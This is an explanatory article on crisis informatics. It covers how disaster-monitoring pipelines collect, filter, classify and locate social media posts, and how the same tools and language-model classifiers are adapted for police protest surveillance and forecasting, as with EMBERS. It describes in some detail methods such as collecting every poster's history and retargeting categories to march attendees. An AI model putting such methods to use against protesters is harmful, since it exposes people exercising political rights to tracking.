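# Social media monitoring tools in disaster response and protest surveillance

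## What crisis informatics is and why protests come into it

Social media monitoring tools are programs that gather public posts from platforms such as X and Facebook, pick out the ones on a given subject, and present them as search results, a map or a stream of alerts. Emergency managers use them during floods, wildfires and earthquakes to learn what has happened and who needs help. Police forces and intelligence offices use them to follow protests, among other things, and to find out where a crowd is, who is talking about it and when the next one is due. They often use the same kind of software as emergency managers, and sometimes the same product.

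Research on the disaster side is called crisis informatics. Chris Hagar, an information scientist, coined the term in 2006 in a paper about designing a university course. Hagar's *Crisis informatics* (2012) defined the field as the study of how information, people and technologies connect in crises and disasters. Leysia Palen's group at the University of Colorado took up the term early, and Palen's *Online Social Media in Crisis Events* (2008) similarly defined the field as covering the technical, social and information sides of disasters. A year later, Palen and colleagues described emergency response as "an expanded social system" (quoted in Reuter and Kaufhold, *Crisis Informatics*), in which the public produces and passes on information alongside officials. Reviews of the field still repeat this idea.

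In the older view of disasters, officials issued information and the public received it. Palen's evidence against this view came from two events in 2007. After the Virginia Tech shootings, people around the world used Facebook, Wikipedia and other sites to work out who had died. Together, their lists named the victims correctly before the university did, although no single list was complete. During the southern California wildfires that October, residents turned to one another because the broadcast news was too general and often wrong. Palen's questionnaire on the fires drew 279 complete responses from a group that leaned towards technology, yet just under 10 percent of them had used Twitter.

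Crisis informatics developed around Twitter (now X), largely because researchers could access its posts more easily than Facebook's. Hagar told Information Age that official and informal information travelled through separate channels as late as 2001, and that social media put both on one platform. Agencies can now read what neighbours used to tell each other by phone, which is as useful to a police intelligence unit as to a flood response team.

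Researchers differ on whether protests count as crises. Hagar's 2012 list of crises includes earthquakes, floods, terrorist attacks, pandemics, nuclear crises and war, but not protests. Yet "political disruption in North Africa and the Middle East" is among the human-made crises that motivate Hagar's collection *Crisis Information Management*. Reuter, Hughes and Kaufhold (2018), in *Social Media in Crisis Management*, classify political uprisings as human-induced disasters, alongside shootings and terror attacks. Their table of case studies lists the Egyptian and Tunisian revolutions of 2011 in the same column as hurricanes. The studies behind those two entries mostly examined how protesters used social media. The one on Tunisia, for instance, described how social media linked young activists across cities and drew people to weekly demonstrations. Still, a software designer who follows this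 classification will build a single feed of "incidents" that includes both revolutions and tsunamis.

### What emergency managers want from posts

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media for Emergencies and Disasters* distinguishes between sending out warnings and taking in what people post. Agencies still use social media mostly to send information out. For *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025), Purohit, Buntain and colleagues surveyed emergency professionals in the United States and Europe in 2022, analysed 153 responses and then interviewed 11 people. Over three quarters of respondents said their agency used social media daily or weekly, and public communication was the most common purpose.

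Most respondents saw very high value in posts for judging how large a disaster is, what damage it has done and what other agencies are doing. They rated posts lower for learning what individual victims need. Interviewees liked video, one of them because it shows how deep the water is and whether it has entered people's houses. They complained that posts often leave out location and can be inaccurate. Thirty-six percent of respondents chose a lack of staff or management support as the most critical barrier to using social media in an emergency operations center, and 29 percent chose unverified information.

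About 24 percent of responses listed monitoring tied to a particular incident as a use of the agency's tools, while fewer than 20 percent listed continuous monitoring. The gap is small, and Purohit and colleagues suggest that continuous monitoring is rarer because agencies lack the staff for it. This matters for protests because, if they are right, emergency managers are kept from monitoring all the time mostly by a lack of staff, and software that reads posts without staff removes that limit.

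Practitioners and researchers seek what they call situational awareness, an up-to-date picture of what is happening, where, and to whom that is good enough to act on. The term comes largely from military and aviation work. In *Microblogging During Two Natural Hazards Events*, Vieweg, Hughes and colleagues (2010) borrowed an older definition, "all knowledge that is accessible and can be integrated into a coherent picture", and asked how much of that knowledge Twitter could supply. They compared the Red River floods and the Oklahoma grassfires of spring 2009. Among posts by local people about the emergency, 40 percent of those about the fires included a place name, address or similar clue, against 18 percent of those about the floods. Location needed stating more often in the fires because a grassfire could start anywhere, while local people already knew where the Red River was.

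### Following an event and following a person

Event monitoring follows what happens at a place, while person tracking follows an identified individual or group over time. Most of what the surveyed emergency managers wanted is event monitoring, but disaster tools do more than that.

The method Vieweg and colleagues used to study disasters could easily be used to monitor protests. They began with keywords such as "redriver" and "okfire", and the flood search returned 13,153 posts by 4,983 authors. They then collected every author's entire stream to see how those posts fitted into the author's wider use of Twitter. This produced 4,592,466 posts, about 350 for each one the search had found, and presumably most had nothing to do with the flood. Finally, they read accounts by hand to find people who lived nearby, and identified 49 in the flood set and 46 in the fire set.

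The purpose was harmless, and the posts were public. The procedure only involves searching for an event and then collecting the posting history of everyone who turns up. If the search term were the name of a march instead of "redriver", the same procedure would produce a file on each person who mentioned it.

Rescue work can resemble surveillance because responders sometimes have to find one particular person. A county planner told Purohit and colleagues that staff flag replies with no location and write back to ask where the person is. Some people refuse to say because they "don't want to give their information to the government". Rescue still differs from tracking, since the person has usually asked to be found and the agency has no reason to keep looking once help arrives.

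Event monitoring can also be harmful. A live map of a crowd can guide an arrest team as well as an ambulance. Keeping names out of a tool removes one danger at a protest, but police could still use the map to make arrests.

### Tools that changed hands

The best-known crisis map, Ushahidi, began with political violence. After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, the government banned live broadcasts, and the blogger Ory Okolloh asked readers to send in accounts of violence that the press was not reporting. She soon received more than one blog could handle. According to Okolloh's *Ushahidi, or 'testimony'*, she appealed publicly to Kenyan programmers on January 3, 2008, volunteers formed a group within a day or two, and the website was working less than a week later. The site, whose name is Swahili for "testimony", let people report incidents online or by text message and placed them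 on a map. One motive for creating it, according to Global Voices' *Kenya cyberactivism in the aftermath of political violence* (2008), was concern that the media were undercounting the dead and injured.

Staff checked each report by hand before publishing it, and marked the credible ones they could not confirm. When somebody reported violence in the town of Garissa, others wrote in within hours to say there was none. The team then rebuilt the software so that anyone could download it and use it to map other crises.

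Soden and Palen note in *From Crowdsourced Mapping to Community Mapping* that the Haiti earthquake of January 12, 2010 was the first disaster caused by a natural hazard to which Ushahidi responded. The existing relief system let international teams share information with each other but had no good way to collect it from Haitians. The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010) describes how volunteers abroad filled this gap. They gathered text messages and posts from blogs, Twitter and Facebook, and mapped reports of trapped people, medical emergencies and shortages of food, water and shelter. Responders on the ground soon began using the map to decide where to send resources. The hardest part was verifying and sorting the large number of reports, which the volunteers also did by hand.

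So a tool for recording political violence became a tool for earthquake relief with little change to its design. Other tools came from marketing. In 2012 the American Red Cross opened a center in Washington to watch social media for signs of disaster and need. It ran on Radian6, a Salesforce monitoring service that, according to Salesforce, more than half of the Fortune 100 used. InformationWeek's *Inside Red Cross Social Media Command Center* traces the model to the "listening center" Dell set up for its own business in late 2010. Dell (2012) called the Red Cross version the first social media command center devoted to humanitarian aid. The tools that Purohit's respondents named had similar origins. Hootsuite and Sprout Social help businesses run their social media accounts, and Dataminr, which sells real-time alerts, found early customers in finance.

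Police and homeland security offices have also used disaster and emergency monitoring to watch demonstrations. A map of who needs help could expose the people who supplied the information, and Okolloh had encountered this fear by 2009. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where the team tried Ushahidi next, people worried about reprisals if they sent in reports. The team answered that reports could be anonymous and general.

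Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) describes a coordinated campaign against young protesters in Kenya between June 2024 and July 2025, in which the authorities and allied groups used digital platforms against the people organizing on them. Activists also keep records of protests. Amnesty International Kenya's *OdipoDev and AIK release the Freedom Index half year 2026 report* (2026) lists 1,292 protest events between January 2025 and June 2026, as part of a record of how the state responds to them. A rights group and a police force may both want to know when and where each protest took place, but they use that information differently.

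### Why the same offices handle both

US emergency management follows an "all-hazards" approach, in which one staff and one operations center prepare for any kind of emergency, and many local plans list civil unrest along with floods and chemical spills. Federal homeland security grants can also pay for both police intelligence work and disaster preparedness. When a county buys a social media monitoring subscription for hurricane season, someone in the same operations center is likely to want to use it to follow protests as well.

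Changes in federal law have made it easier to extend disaster monitoring to protests. The Department of Homeland Security runs a National Operations Center that covers natural disasters, terrorism and "other man-made" disasters. The U.S. Code's *National Operations Center* (2011) section defined situational awareness as information that could serve as a basis for managing incidents. Congress amended the definition in 2016, and the current *National Operations Center* section adds "steady-state activity", meaning ordinary work between incidents. The same amendment replaced "in the event of" a disaster with "events, threats, and incidents involving" one. Neither version mentions protests, and the center's duty remains tied to disasters and terrorism. But the newer wording also covers the period before anything has happened, which is when an office would watch a planned demonstration.

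Police are also first responders in almost any disaster. They close roads, clear neighborhoods and search for the missing, so they have a good claim to the same alerts as the fire service. The Department of Homeland Security's Virtual Social Media Working Group, which advised agencies on using social media before, during and after emergencies, included members from law enforcement, emergency management, fire, public health and the utilities, according to the trade magazine EHS Today. In February 2014, members of the group joined a trial at Camp Roberts, California, which the department hosted with the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Naval Postgraduate School. *Social Media and Situational Awareness at a Joint Interagency Field Exploration* (2014) describes the trial, which examined how far social media could help agencies meet their existing information needs. Soden and Palen list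 earlier experiments at Camp Roberts among the settings where volunteers in the Haiti response had made their contacts.

Membership lists and trials show who worked together, but not whether anyone in the group watched a protest. They do show why sorting users by job title fails. If a vendor refuses all police customers, it also cuts off officers who are evacuating a flooded street, but if it accepts them, it has to consider what they search for on other days.

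Several actors could try to allow monitoring for disaster response and refuse it for protest surveillance. Platforms can attach conditions to their data, vendors can decline to send certain alerts, designers can leave out functions that follow people, and legislators and courts can bind the agencies themselves. Companies that train AI models have recently become involved too, because generative models can sort and summarize more posts than any emergency office could have the staff to handle, and these companies write rules about what customers may do. Each actor sees a different part of the process, and some see very little of it. It is unclear which of them can distinguish a search about a flood from a search about a march and enforce a refusal.

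## How posts are turned into disaster alerts

Systems that turn posts into disaster alerts generally collect posts, discard the irrelevant ones, sort the rest by what they report, decide whether something has happened, estimate where, summarize the result and send it to whoever is on duty, in that order. Some products skip or merge stages, and a large language model can do several at once. The stages fail in different ways, and at each one somebody could try to make the system report disasters such as floods but exclude protest marches.

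### Collecting posts

A collector gathers the posts a platform makes available and passes on those that probably concern the event. It usually selects them by keyword. For *CrisisMMD*, Alam, Ofli and Imran (2018) searched Twitter during seven disasters in 2017 for terms such as "Hurricane Harvey" and "FloodSL", and collected 14.2 million posts, 6.7 million of them for Harvey.

Forecasters name a hurricane days before it lands, so an operator can plan the keywords and hashtags in advance, according to *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025). Earthquakes come without such notice. Alam and colleagues began collecting posts about the Mexico earthquake of September 19, 2017 the next day, after the first hours had passed. Catching those hours requires continuous monitoring, for which most emergency offices lack staff.

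A keyword search for "Harvey" also misses a resident who writes "water in the kitchen" without naming the storm, and it returns posts about anyone called Harvey. An operator can instead draw a box on a map and collect the posts from inside it, but that only works for posts that carry a location, and most don't. A vendor that buys the firehose, the platform's complete real-time stream of public posts, doesn't have to choose a word or a place beforehand. All of these methods depend on the platform's consent. In 2023, X ended free access to its API, the official channel through which software requests posts (*Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*, 2025).

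### Filtering out the irrelevant

The filter makes a yes-or-no decision about each collected post. *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) describes an early and much-cited example from Japan, a system that monitored Twitter for earthquakes. A search for "earthquake" also returned posts from people attending an earthquake conference, and "shaking" returned posts about shaking hands. Posts about yesterday's earthquake were true but useless for an alarm.

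Sakaki and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard program that learns from labelled examples to separate two groups, on a set of posts that included 597 genuine reports. It used three kinds of clue: the post's length and the search word's position in it, the words the post contained, and the words just before and after the search word. For the "earthquake" search, 64 percent of the posts it flagged were real reports (its precision), and it caught 87.5 percent of the real reports (its recall). Length and position alone did exactly as well as all the clues together, because people who have just felt an earthquake write very short posts.

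Simple filtering rules can lose more useful posts than a weak classifier. Alam and colleagues wanted posts with pictures, so they removed those without an image, then those not in English, single-word posts and near-duplicates. They kept 1,241 of 383,341 posts about the Mexico earthquake and 501 of 207,729 about an earthquake on the border of Iraq and Iran. Losing that many posts may be acceptable for a research dataset, but an emergency office that used the same language rule would have discarded most of what local people wrote.

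### Sorting by need or damage

A relevant post may report a collapsed bridge or just offer prayers, and a duty officer needs to tell them apart. Sorting software therefore labels each post. Researchers train and test this software on sets of posts that people have labelled by hand, and three of these sets are used repeatedly.

| Dataset | Events | Size | Labels | Attacks or other human-caused crises |
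|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrisisLexT26 | 26 crises, 2012–2013 | About 1,000 labelled posts per crisis | Whether the post is informative, what type of information it holds, and its source | Yes, including the Boston Marathon bombing, but no protests |
| CrisisMMD | 7 disasters, 2017 | 16,097 posts with 18,126 images | Whether it is informative, type of information, severity of damage | No |
| HumAID | 19 disasters, 2016–2019 | About 77,000 posts | Ten categories, such as urgent needs, injured or dead people, and infrastructure damage | No |

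Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo (2015) introduced the CrisisLexT26 dataset in *What to Expect When the Unexpected Happens*. They separated natural from human-induced crises to see how the posts differed. According to the magazine Government Technology, sympathy and emotional support made up 20 percent of posts on average across the 26 crises, and infrastructure and utilities made up 7 percent.

The two later sets, CrisisMMD and HumAID, cover a narrower range of events, all of them earthquakes, storms, floods or wildfires. Alam and colleagues' instructions to the CrisisMMD labellers defined humanitarian aid as including help for victims of wars and conflicts, but the set contains no such events. Nearly all recent studies use HumAID. A high score on it is evidence of how well software handles natural disasters such as hurricanes, but not much evidence of how it would handle a bombing or a riot.

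HumAID's categories also vary widely in size. *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts 21,278 posts about rescue, volunteering or donations, but only 358 about missing or found people. A program can score well overall and still be useless at identifying posts about missing or found people, so researchers often report macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

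#### From volunteers to language models

A classifier trained on one disaster does worse on the next, so labels from past disasters are of limited use. The Qatar Computing Research Institute built AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response) to train classifiers during the disaster itself. An operator starts a collection by keyword or area and chooses the categories. Volunteers label a sample of the incoming posts, and the software trains a classifier on their labels, applies it to the remaining posts, and retrains it as more labels arrive. AIDR sorted posts fast enough for use in a live disaster, but someone still had to recruit the volunteers and keep them labelling.

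Cobb, McCarthy and colleagues interviewed emergency managers and digital volunteers for *Designing for the Deluge* (2014) and found that people still did most of this work by hand. They reported that automatic classifiers were typically around 80 percent accurate, and that the best precision, 90 percent, came from one trained on posts from the same event. They also worried that a classifier could score well by learning that posts with web links are usually relevant, and so favour news that everyone already has over a resident's own report.

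RoBERTa, a language model, performed best in the original 2021 tests on HumAID, with an F1 of 0.781, according to ROC HCI's *HumAID* summary. That average gives more weight to the common categories, which raises the score. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.75 for later models of the same general kind. All of these models needed tens of thousands of labelled posts for training.

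Large language models can sort posts from a written description of the categories, without any training on disaster data. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested six models on posts from all 19 disasters in the HumAID dataset and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o did best. The models were weakest on floods, and they did worse on English-language posts from countries where English is not the native language. Giving them a few sample posts for each category barely helped.

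*LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (Ativo, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared models on posts from ten disasters in the HumAID dataset. GPT-4o, with no training on the task, reached a macro-F1 of 0.641, while a much smaller model trained on all the labelled posts reached 0.678. The newer GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.885 on posts about injured or dead people but 0.526 on posts about requests or urgent needs.

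The labels seem to be part of the problem. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 posts from the ten pairs of categories that their own model most often confused, and it agreed with the human labels only 22 percent of the time. For "other relevant information" and "not humanitarian", agreement was 3 percent. Choosing between the two at random would give about 50 percent, which suggests that GPT-4 and the labellers consistently applied different criteria. If so, the scores understate how well these models interpret posts, and a stronger model won't necessarily score higher.

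Errors on urgent needs are harder to blame on a vague definition, since that category is clearly defined. Imran and colleagues found that GPT-4o put 24 percent of these posts under rescue, volunteering or donation effort because it confused calls for help with reports of help already on its way. Small models instead flag too many posts as urgent. Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, tested seven that run on a laptop with no internet connection. One, Gemma 2, found 82 percent of the urgent requests, but only 9 percent of the posts it flagged were urgent requests. The best of the seven, Qwen3, scored 0.394 on urgent requests and 0.894 on injured or dead people.

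Training improves accuracy a great deal, and it has become cheap. Han and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that sorted 42 percent of posts correctly. Adjusting about 2 percent of its parameters on a single graphics card raised its accuracy to 80 percent. Ativo and colleagues used GPT-4o to label posts, a job AIDR left to volunteers, and then trained a small model on the result. With only five human-labelled posts per category, the small model reached a macro-F1 of 0.608, against 0.423 without GPT-4o's labels. They estimated that this would cost about $36 per disaster and take under an hour on a powerful computing cluster. Sending every post to GPT-4o instead cost them $17.83 for 6,463 posts. At that rate, the 6.7 million posts about Harvey would cost roughly $18,000.

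For protests, the important change is probably that agencies can redefine categories more easily. Imran and colleagues explain that an agency that wanted new categories used to need a new set of human-labelled posts. With a language model, the categories are a few lines of text in the instructions. Replacing "displaced people and evacuations" with "people planning to attend a march" takes a minute, and when the model runs on the agency's own laptop, no outside company sees the edit. None of these studies tested how accurately the models would sort posts into such a category.

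### Deciding that an event has begun

Detection means deciding from the filtered posts whether to raise an alarm. Sakaki and colleagues treated each Twitter user as an unreliable sensor. Their system searched for "earthquake" and "shaking" every three seconds and ran each result through the filter. It then had to determine how many posts needed to pass the filter to justify an alarm.

If each flagged post is wrong with probability p and the posts are independent, the chance that all n of them are wrong is pⁿ. An earthquake has happened unless every post is wrong, so its probability is 1 − pⁿ. Sakaki and colleagues used p = 0.35, which roughly matches their filter's precision, since about 65 percent of flagged posts were right. One post then gives a probability of 0.65, three give 0.957, five give 0.995 and ten give 0.99997. The system raised an alarm above 0.95, so three independent posts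 were enough.

The full model also allows for people posting late because they were asleep or busy. After an earthquake, new reports fall off exponentially, at a rate Sakaki and colleagues estimated as 0.34 per time step. If one person posts at the start, the expected total is about 3.5 posts, however long the system waits. That is enough to raise the estimated probability of an earthquake above 0.95 but not to 0.99, which takes about 4.4 posts. An operator who wants fewer than one false alarm in a hundred can't rely on a single early report, though two are enough after a short wait.

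The system worked well for earthquakes. Over two months in 2009 it detected 24 of the 25 earthquakes that reached at least 3 on the Japanese intensity scale, the level that most people indoors feel. In a sample of ten earthquakes it sent its e-mail between 19 and 95 seconds after the shock, while the official announcement took about six minutes on average to reach television. One of the ten, in the sea between Kyushu and Shikoku, drew only three matching posts in ten minutes. Sakaki and colleagues hoped that the e-mail would sometimes reach people before the shaking, which travels at 3 to 7 kilometres per second. With a delay of 30 seconds, it could only do so for people at least 90 kilometres away, and often much further.

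The formula's weak point is its assumption that posts are independent. Suppose one person mistakes a passing truck for an earthquake and nine others repost the message. For ten posts, the formula gives a probability of 0.99997 that there was an earthquake, but the system still has only one observation, so the correct probability is still 0.65. The chance that all ten posts are wrong is 0.35, more than twelve thousand times the formula's figure. If the ten posts trace back to three separate witnesses, the correct probability is 0.957. The calculation should use the number of independent witnesses, which a stream of posts doesn't show directly.

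Sakaki and colleagues checked for this. Whenever a user posted about an event soon after somebody they followed had done so, they counted it as information passing from one to the other. They found very little of this for earthquakes and typhoons, because people were reporting what they had felt themselves, but a lot for the release of a new Nintendo game. So the assumption was reasonable for earthquakes in Japan in 2009, but it becomes less reasonable the more an event depends on word of mouth. Cobb and colleagues noted that only a small fraction of relevant disaster posts contain information that is new to the platform.

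Removing duplicate posts helps. Alam and colleagues compared the wording of posts and treated any pair with a similarity score above 0.7 as duplicates. This catches a repost with a word or two added, but not a rumour that people retell in their own words, or posts from fifty people who all watched the same mistaken news report. The share of flagged posts that are wrong also changes from day to day. On a day with no earthquake, all of them are wrong. If three people at an earthquake conference that day each write their own post and the filter flags all three within a minute, the formula still gives a 0.957 probability of an earthquake.

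The mathematics is not specific to earthquakes. Sakaki and colleagues listed parties, sports events, accidents and political campaigns among the events their approach could detect. *Beyond Trending Topics* (2011), another early paper on event detection, gives both the Iranian election protests and earthquakes as examples of unplanned events. Later researchers tried to forecast unrest.

### Estimating where

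Sakaki and colleagues estimated an event's location from the GPS coordinates attached to posts. Where a post had none, they used the home town in the user's profile, which can be badly wrong for anyone travelling. Of the several ways they tried to combine these points, a particle filter worked best. It scatters many candidate points across the map, gives more weight to those that fit the posts, draws a new set from the heavily weighted ones, and repeats until the points settle in one place. The method also corrected for where Twitter users lived, since otherwise the estimates would drift towards Tokyo.

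Across 25 earthquakes, the average error in the estimated location was 3 degrees of latitude and longitude, or roughly 300 kilometres, compared with 3.6 degrees for a simple weighted average of the posts' locations. That is accurate enough to identify a region of Japan but not a city. The errors were largest at sea and in thinly populated areas, where there were few people to post. The estimate for one earthquake off the far southwestern islands was wrong by almost ten degrees.

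A flood team needs to know which street is affected, and the text of a post is usually a better guide to that than its coordinates. The three datasets in the table label whole posts, so a program trained on them learns to recognize posts that report damage but not to identify the words that name the damaged place. *HUMAID-NER* adds labels for the names inside disaster posts, and other groups use language models to extract both the damage and the place. No extraction method can find a location that a post leaves out, and most local posts about the 2009 Red River floods gave no location.

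### Summarising and alerting

Summarising condenses sorted and located posts into something a person can read in a minute. Older tools grouped similar posts and showed one from each group, or put counts on a map. Language models write a paragraph instead. Both approaches lose information, most likely a lone post from a street that nobody else has mentioned. A written summary can also merge two fires into one, present hearsay as fact, or include something that no post contained. Purohit and colleagues list invented output and bias among the reasons to keep a person involved when lives are at stake.

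The last step is to decide which reports to alert someone about. Molek and colleagues tried to measure whether a post contains enough information for a responder to act on. They adapted six questions from a checklist that British emergency services use for reporting incidents, covering details such as the exact location, hazards, access for responders and the number of people affected. A post scores one point for each question it answers. Of 1,651 posts in the urgent-needs category, 410 answered none of the questions. Only 18 answered four, and none answered more.

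An office can then set a threshold. The small model Gemma 3 filtered posts about urgent needs well. With the threshold at four, it flagged 97 of the 1,651 posts, including 16 of the 18 that belonged there. Reports of injured or dead people were harder to filter. Gemma 3 caught 355 of the 382 relevant posts but flagged almost half of all posts, while Qwen3 flagged a fifth and missed 91 relevant ones. An office has to choose between giving its duty officer more posts to read and missing reports of casualties, and Molek and colleagues argue for catching as many as possible.

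The 16 out of 18 is a best case, because Molek and colleagues used the human labels for the sorting stage to keep sorting errors out of the result. In a live system, the posts would come from a classifier that gets urgent needs wrong most of the time. Molek and colleagues also note that a high score doesn't prove that a responder could act on the post.

### What emergency managers get from it

The scores above all measure agreement with labels, not whether the output helps anyone. The best recent evidence on whether it helps comes from a survey and interviews by Purohit and colleagues. Most of the 153 respondents worked in the United States or Portugal, and about half came from civil protection and emergency management agencies. Only 2 percent came from police or security services, so the study provides very little evidence about how police use the same tools. Purohit and colleagues recruited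 volunteers through professional networks and mailing lists, which probably brought in people who already liked social media.

These people use much simpler tools than the research suggests. More than 30 percent of responses named Hootsuite or TweetDeck, which show and schedule posts but don't sort them into reports of needs or damage. Some respondents just named Twitter or Facebook.

The interviews include some concrete successes. A county planner said pictures and videos showed that many more places had flooded than residents had reported. A volunteer described appealing for news of people missing after a cyclone in Mozambique, then reassuring families that most of the missing had turned up. After the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria, a Portuguese volunteer team located requests for help so that emergency services could direct people to them. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, volunteers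 in Montgomery County, Maryland, gathered and checked posts, and the Qatar Computing Research Institute processed them. In nearly all of these cases, people found or checked the posts. Nobody seems to have measured how often posts led agencies to better decisions than they would have made anyway.

A better classifier would not remove most of the barriers agencies face. Besides staff shortages, unverified posts and missing locations, they have to deal with a public spread across platforms. Interviewees said that WhatsApp, WeChat and Nextdoor hold useful information that they can't easily collect, and one feared that choosing a platform would look like choosing a political party. A state agency interviewee said that state policy banned the use of social media altogether. Others wanted training, and over 60 percent of responses about roles came from people doing more than one job.

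The survey closed in September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Purohit and colleagues expect that some answers would be different now. A language model running on a laptop can now do a first pass through posts that staff in a small county office had no time to read. Staff still have to verify the reports, for example by phoning the fire station to ask whether a bridge is down.

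## What changes when the same system looks for protests

An agency that already has software for finding flood reports needs to change very little to find protests with it. The parts that collect posts, place them on a map and send alerts stay the same, while the filter and the categories need new definitions. The few new functions exist because people organise protests, announcing them in advance and recruiting others to attend. The table covers the stages of a disaster system and then lists these additions.

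| Stage | In a disaster | At a protest | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts | Posts that match chosen words or places | The same | Settings |
| Filtering | Is this post about the disaster? | Is this post about a protest? | New labelled examples, or a new written definition |
| Sorting | Needs, damage, casualties | Cause, type of participant, calls to join, violence | New categories |
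| Detecting | A burst of reports from witnesses | The same for sudden protests, an announcement for planned ones | New threshold, and a different method for planned protests |
| Locating | Place names, coordinates, home towns in profiles | The same, and announcements often name the place | Almost nothing |
| Summarising and alerting | A short report to a duty officer | The same | Settings |
| Notice of planned gatherings | No counterpart | Future dates in calls to protest | New function |
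| Inferring political views | No counterpart | Past posts, or how an area votes | New function |
| Linking accounts | Checks whether people are copying one another | Shows who spreads a call to protest | Similar data, new purpose |
| Identifying organisers | No counterpart | Names of leaders and groups | New function |

### The parts that carry over

Keyword searches return mostly irrelevant posts for protests, as they do for earthquakes. Compton, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest*, describe a system that forecast protests in ten Latin American countries from public posts on Twitter and Tumblr. They found that only about 20 percent of posts containing a word linked to unrest were about unrest, so they kept only posts that also mentioned a future date. On one day in March 2013, 144,167 posts contained such a word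 and 1,512 of those also mentioned a future date. After the step that estimates location, 36 remained, few enough for one person to read in a few minutes.

Earthquake detection has to discount reposts, but a repost of a call to march suggests that somebody else supports it and may come. EMBERS, a forecasting system built for US intelligence, therefore ignored calls to protest on Twitter until users had reposted them at least 20 times. Compton and colleagues say they treat social media as a "news source", whereas Sakaki and colleagues had treated it as a "sensor". A single announcement from a trade union can be enough to forecast a strike.

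The filter is easy to retrain for protests if someone pays people to label posts. For *Filtering Tweets for Social Unrest* (2017), Mishler, Wonus and colleagues collected 33.9 million posts using 709 Arabic terms, some from police and military vocabularies. Two and later three Arabic speakers spent 21 weeks labelling 21,711 posts as relevant to social unrest or not. A support vector machine, the same kind of program that filtered the earthquake posts in Japan, then reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.87. Mishler and colleagues defined unrest as the public expression of discontent, including peaceful protest and sporadic violence, so their filter did not distinguish between the two.

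### Notice of planned gatherings

Weather services warn emergency managers about hurricanes, while the warning of a protest comes from its organisers. In *Planned Protest Modeling in News and Social Media*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2015) examined the background of 288 protests in Latin America and found that 225 had been the subject of public messages beforehand. Only 49 were clearly spontaneous. They argue that planning is the norm because large protests are more likely to succeed, and organisers have to tell people when and where to come to draw a large crowd.

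Their program looks for language about organising a protest in news articles, blogs, Twitter posts and Facebook event pages. It works out the date, so that "on Friday" in a post from June 10, 2014 becomes June 13, and infers the city. In March 2014 it had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.51. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.19 days and 45 kilometres, much closer than the earthquake system's estimates, presumably because organisers say where to meet.

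Forecasts from Twitter alone had a precision of 0.97 but caught only 15 percent of the protests. Forecasts from news and blogs caught 35 percent and gave 4.57 days' notice, compared with 2.82 for Twitter. Most organisers in these countries evidently still used the press, so an agency without any social media access could have forecast a good share of the protests.

### EMBERS and how its forecasts were scored

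The planned-protest program was one of five models in EMBERS. A team led from Virginia Tech built the system with money from IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that it had run around the clock since November 2012, without human intervention, and sent about 40 warnings a day. The system covered Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group likely to protest, the reason and a probability.

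Besides posts and news, EMBERS used exchange rates, databases of political events and counts of people using Tor, software that hides a user's location. It also forecast influenza and rare diseases, using satellite weather data and restaurant cancellations. The same collectors therefore supplied data for both the public health and protest forecasts, which differed mainly in the models applied afterwards.

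Of the other four models, one linked the daily volume of protest-related words and the economic data to past protests. A second started from a few general words and expanded its own vocabulary, which is how it detected in 2014 that Venezuelans were protesting about a shortage of toilet paper. A third tracked how a topic spread from one Twitter account to the next, and the last predicted that recent patterns would repeat. A final stage removed duplicate warnings and suppressed weak ones.

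MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, scored the forecasts independently. Its analysts listed the protests that newspapers reported each month and matched them to the warnings. A match earned up to one point each for the date, place, reason and group. The date score fell by a seventh of a point for each day of error, and the place score gave a third of a point each for the right country, state and city.

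These rules were generous in two ways. First, the basic rules allowed a match if the warning named the right country and a date within seven days of the protest. If EMBERS predicted a protest in the wrong state, six days off, for the wrong reason and by the wrong group, the warning would earn a seventh of a point for the date, a third for the country and a third for predicting unrest at all. That is about 0.8 out of 4, and the warning could still count as a successful forecast. Second, lead time was measured from the warning to the newspaper report, so a warning issued on the morning of a march that the papers covered the next day had a lead time of one day.

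In one month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report in detail, precision was 0.69, recall 0.82, lead time 8.88 days and the average score 3.11. The average hides large differences between countries. In Brazil, EMBERS caught every protest on the list, but 55 percent of its warnings matched nothing. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, give the results against IARPA's targets over three years:

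| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | IARPA target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
| Quality score (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The matching rules were loose and there were hundreds of protests a month to match, so a comparison with a simple baseline is more informative than these totals. A model that extrapolated from the previous three months scored about 0.4 points lower than EMBERS under the loose rules, and a full point lower when warnings had to fall within 300 kilometres of the protest. EMBERS was clearly better, mostly because it named the right city.

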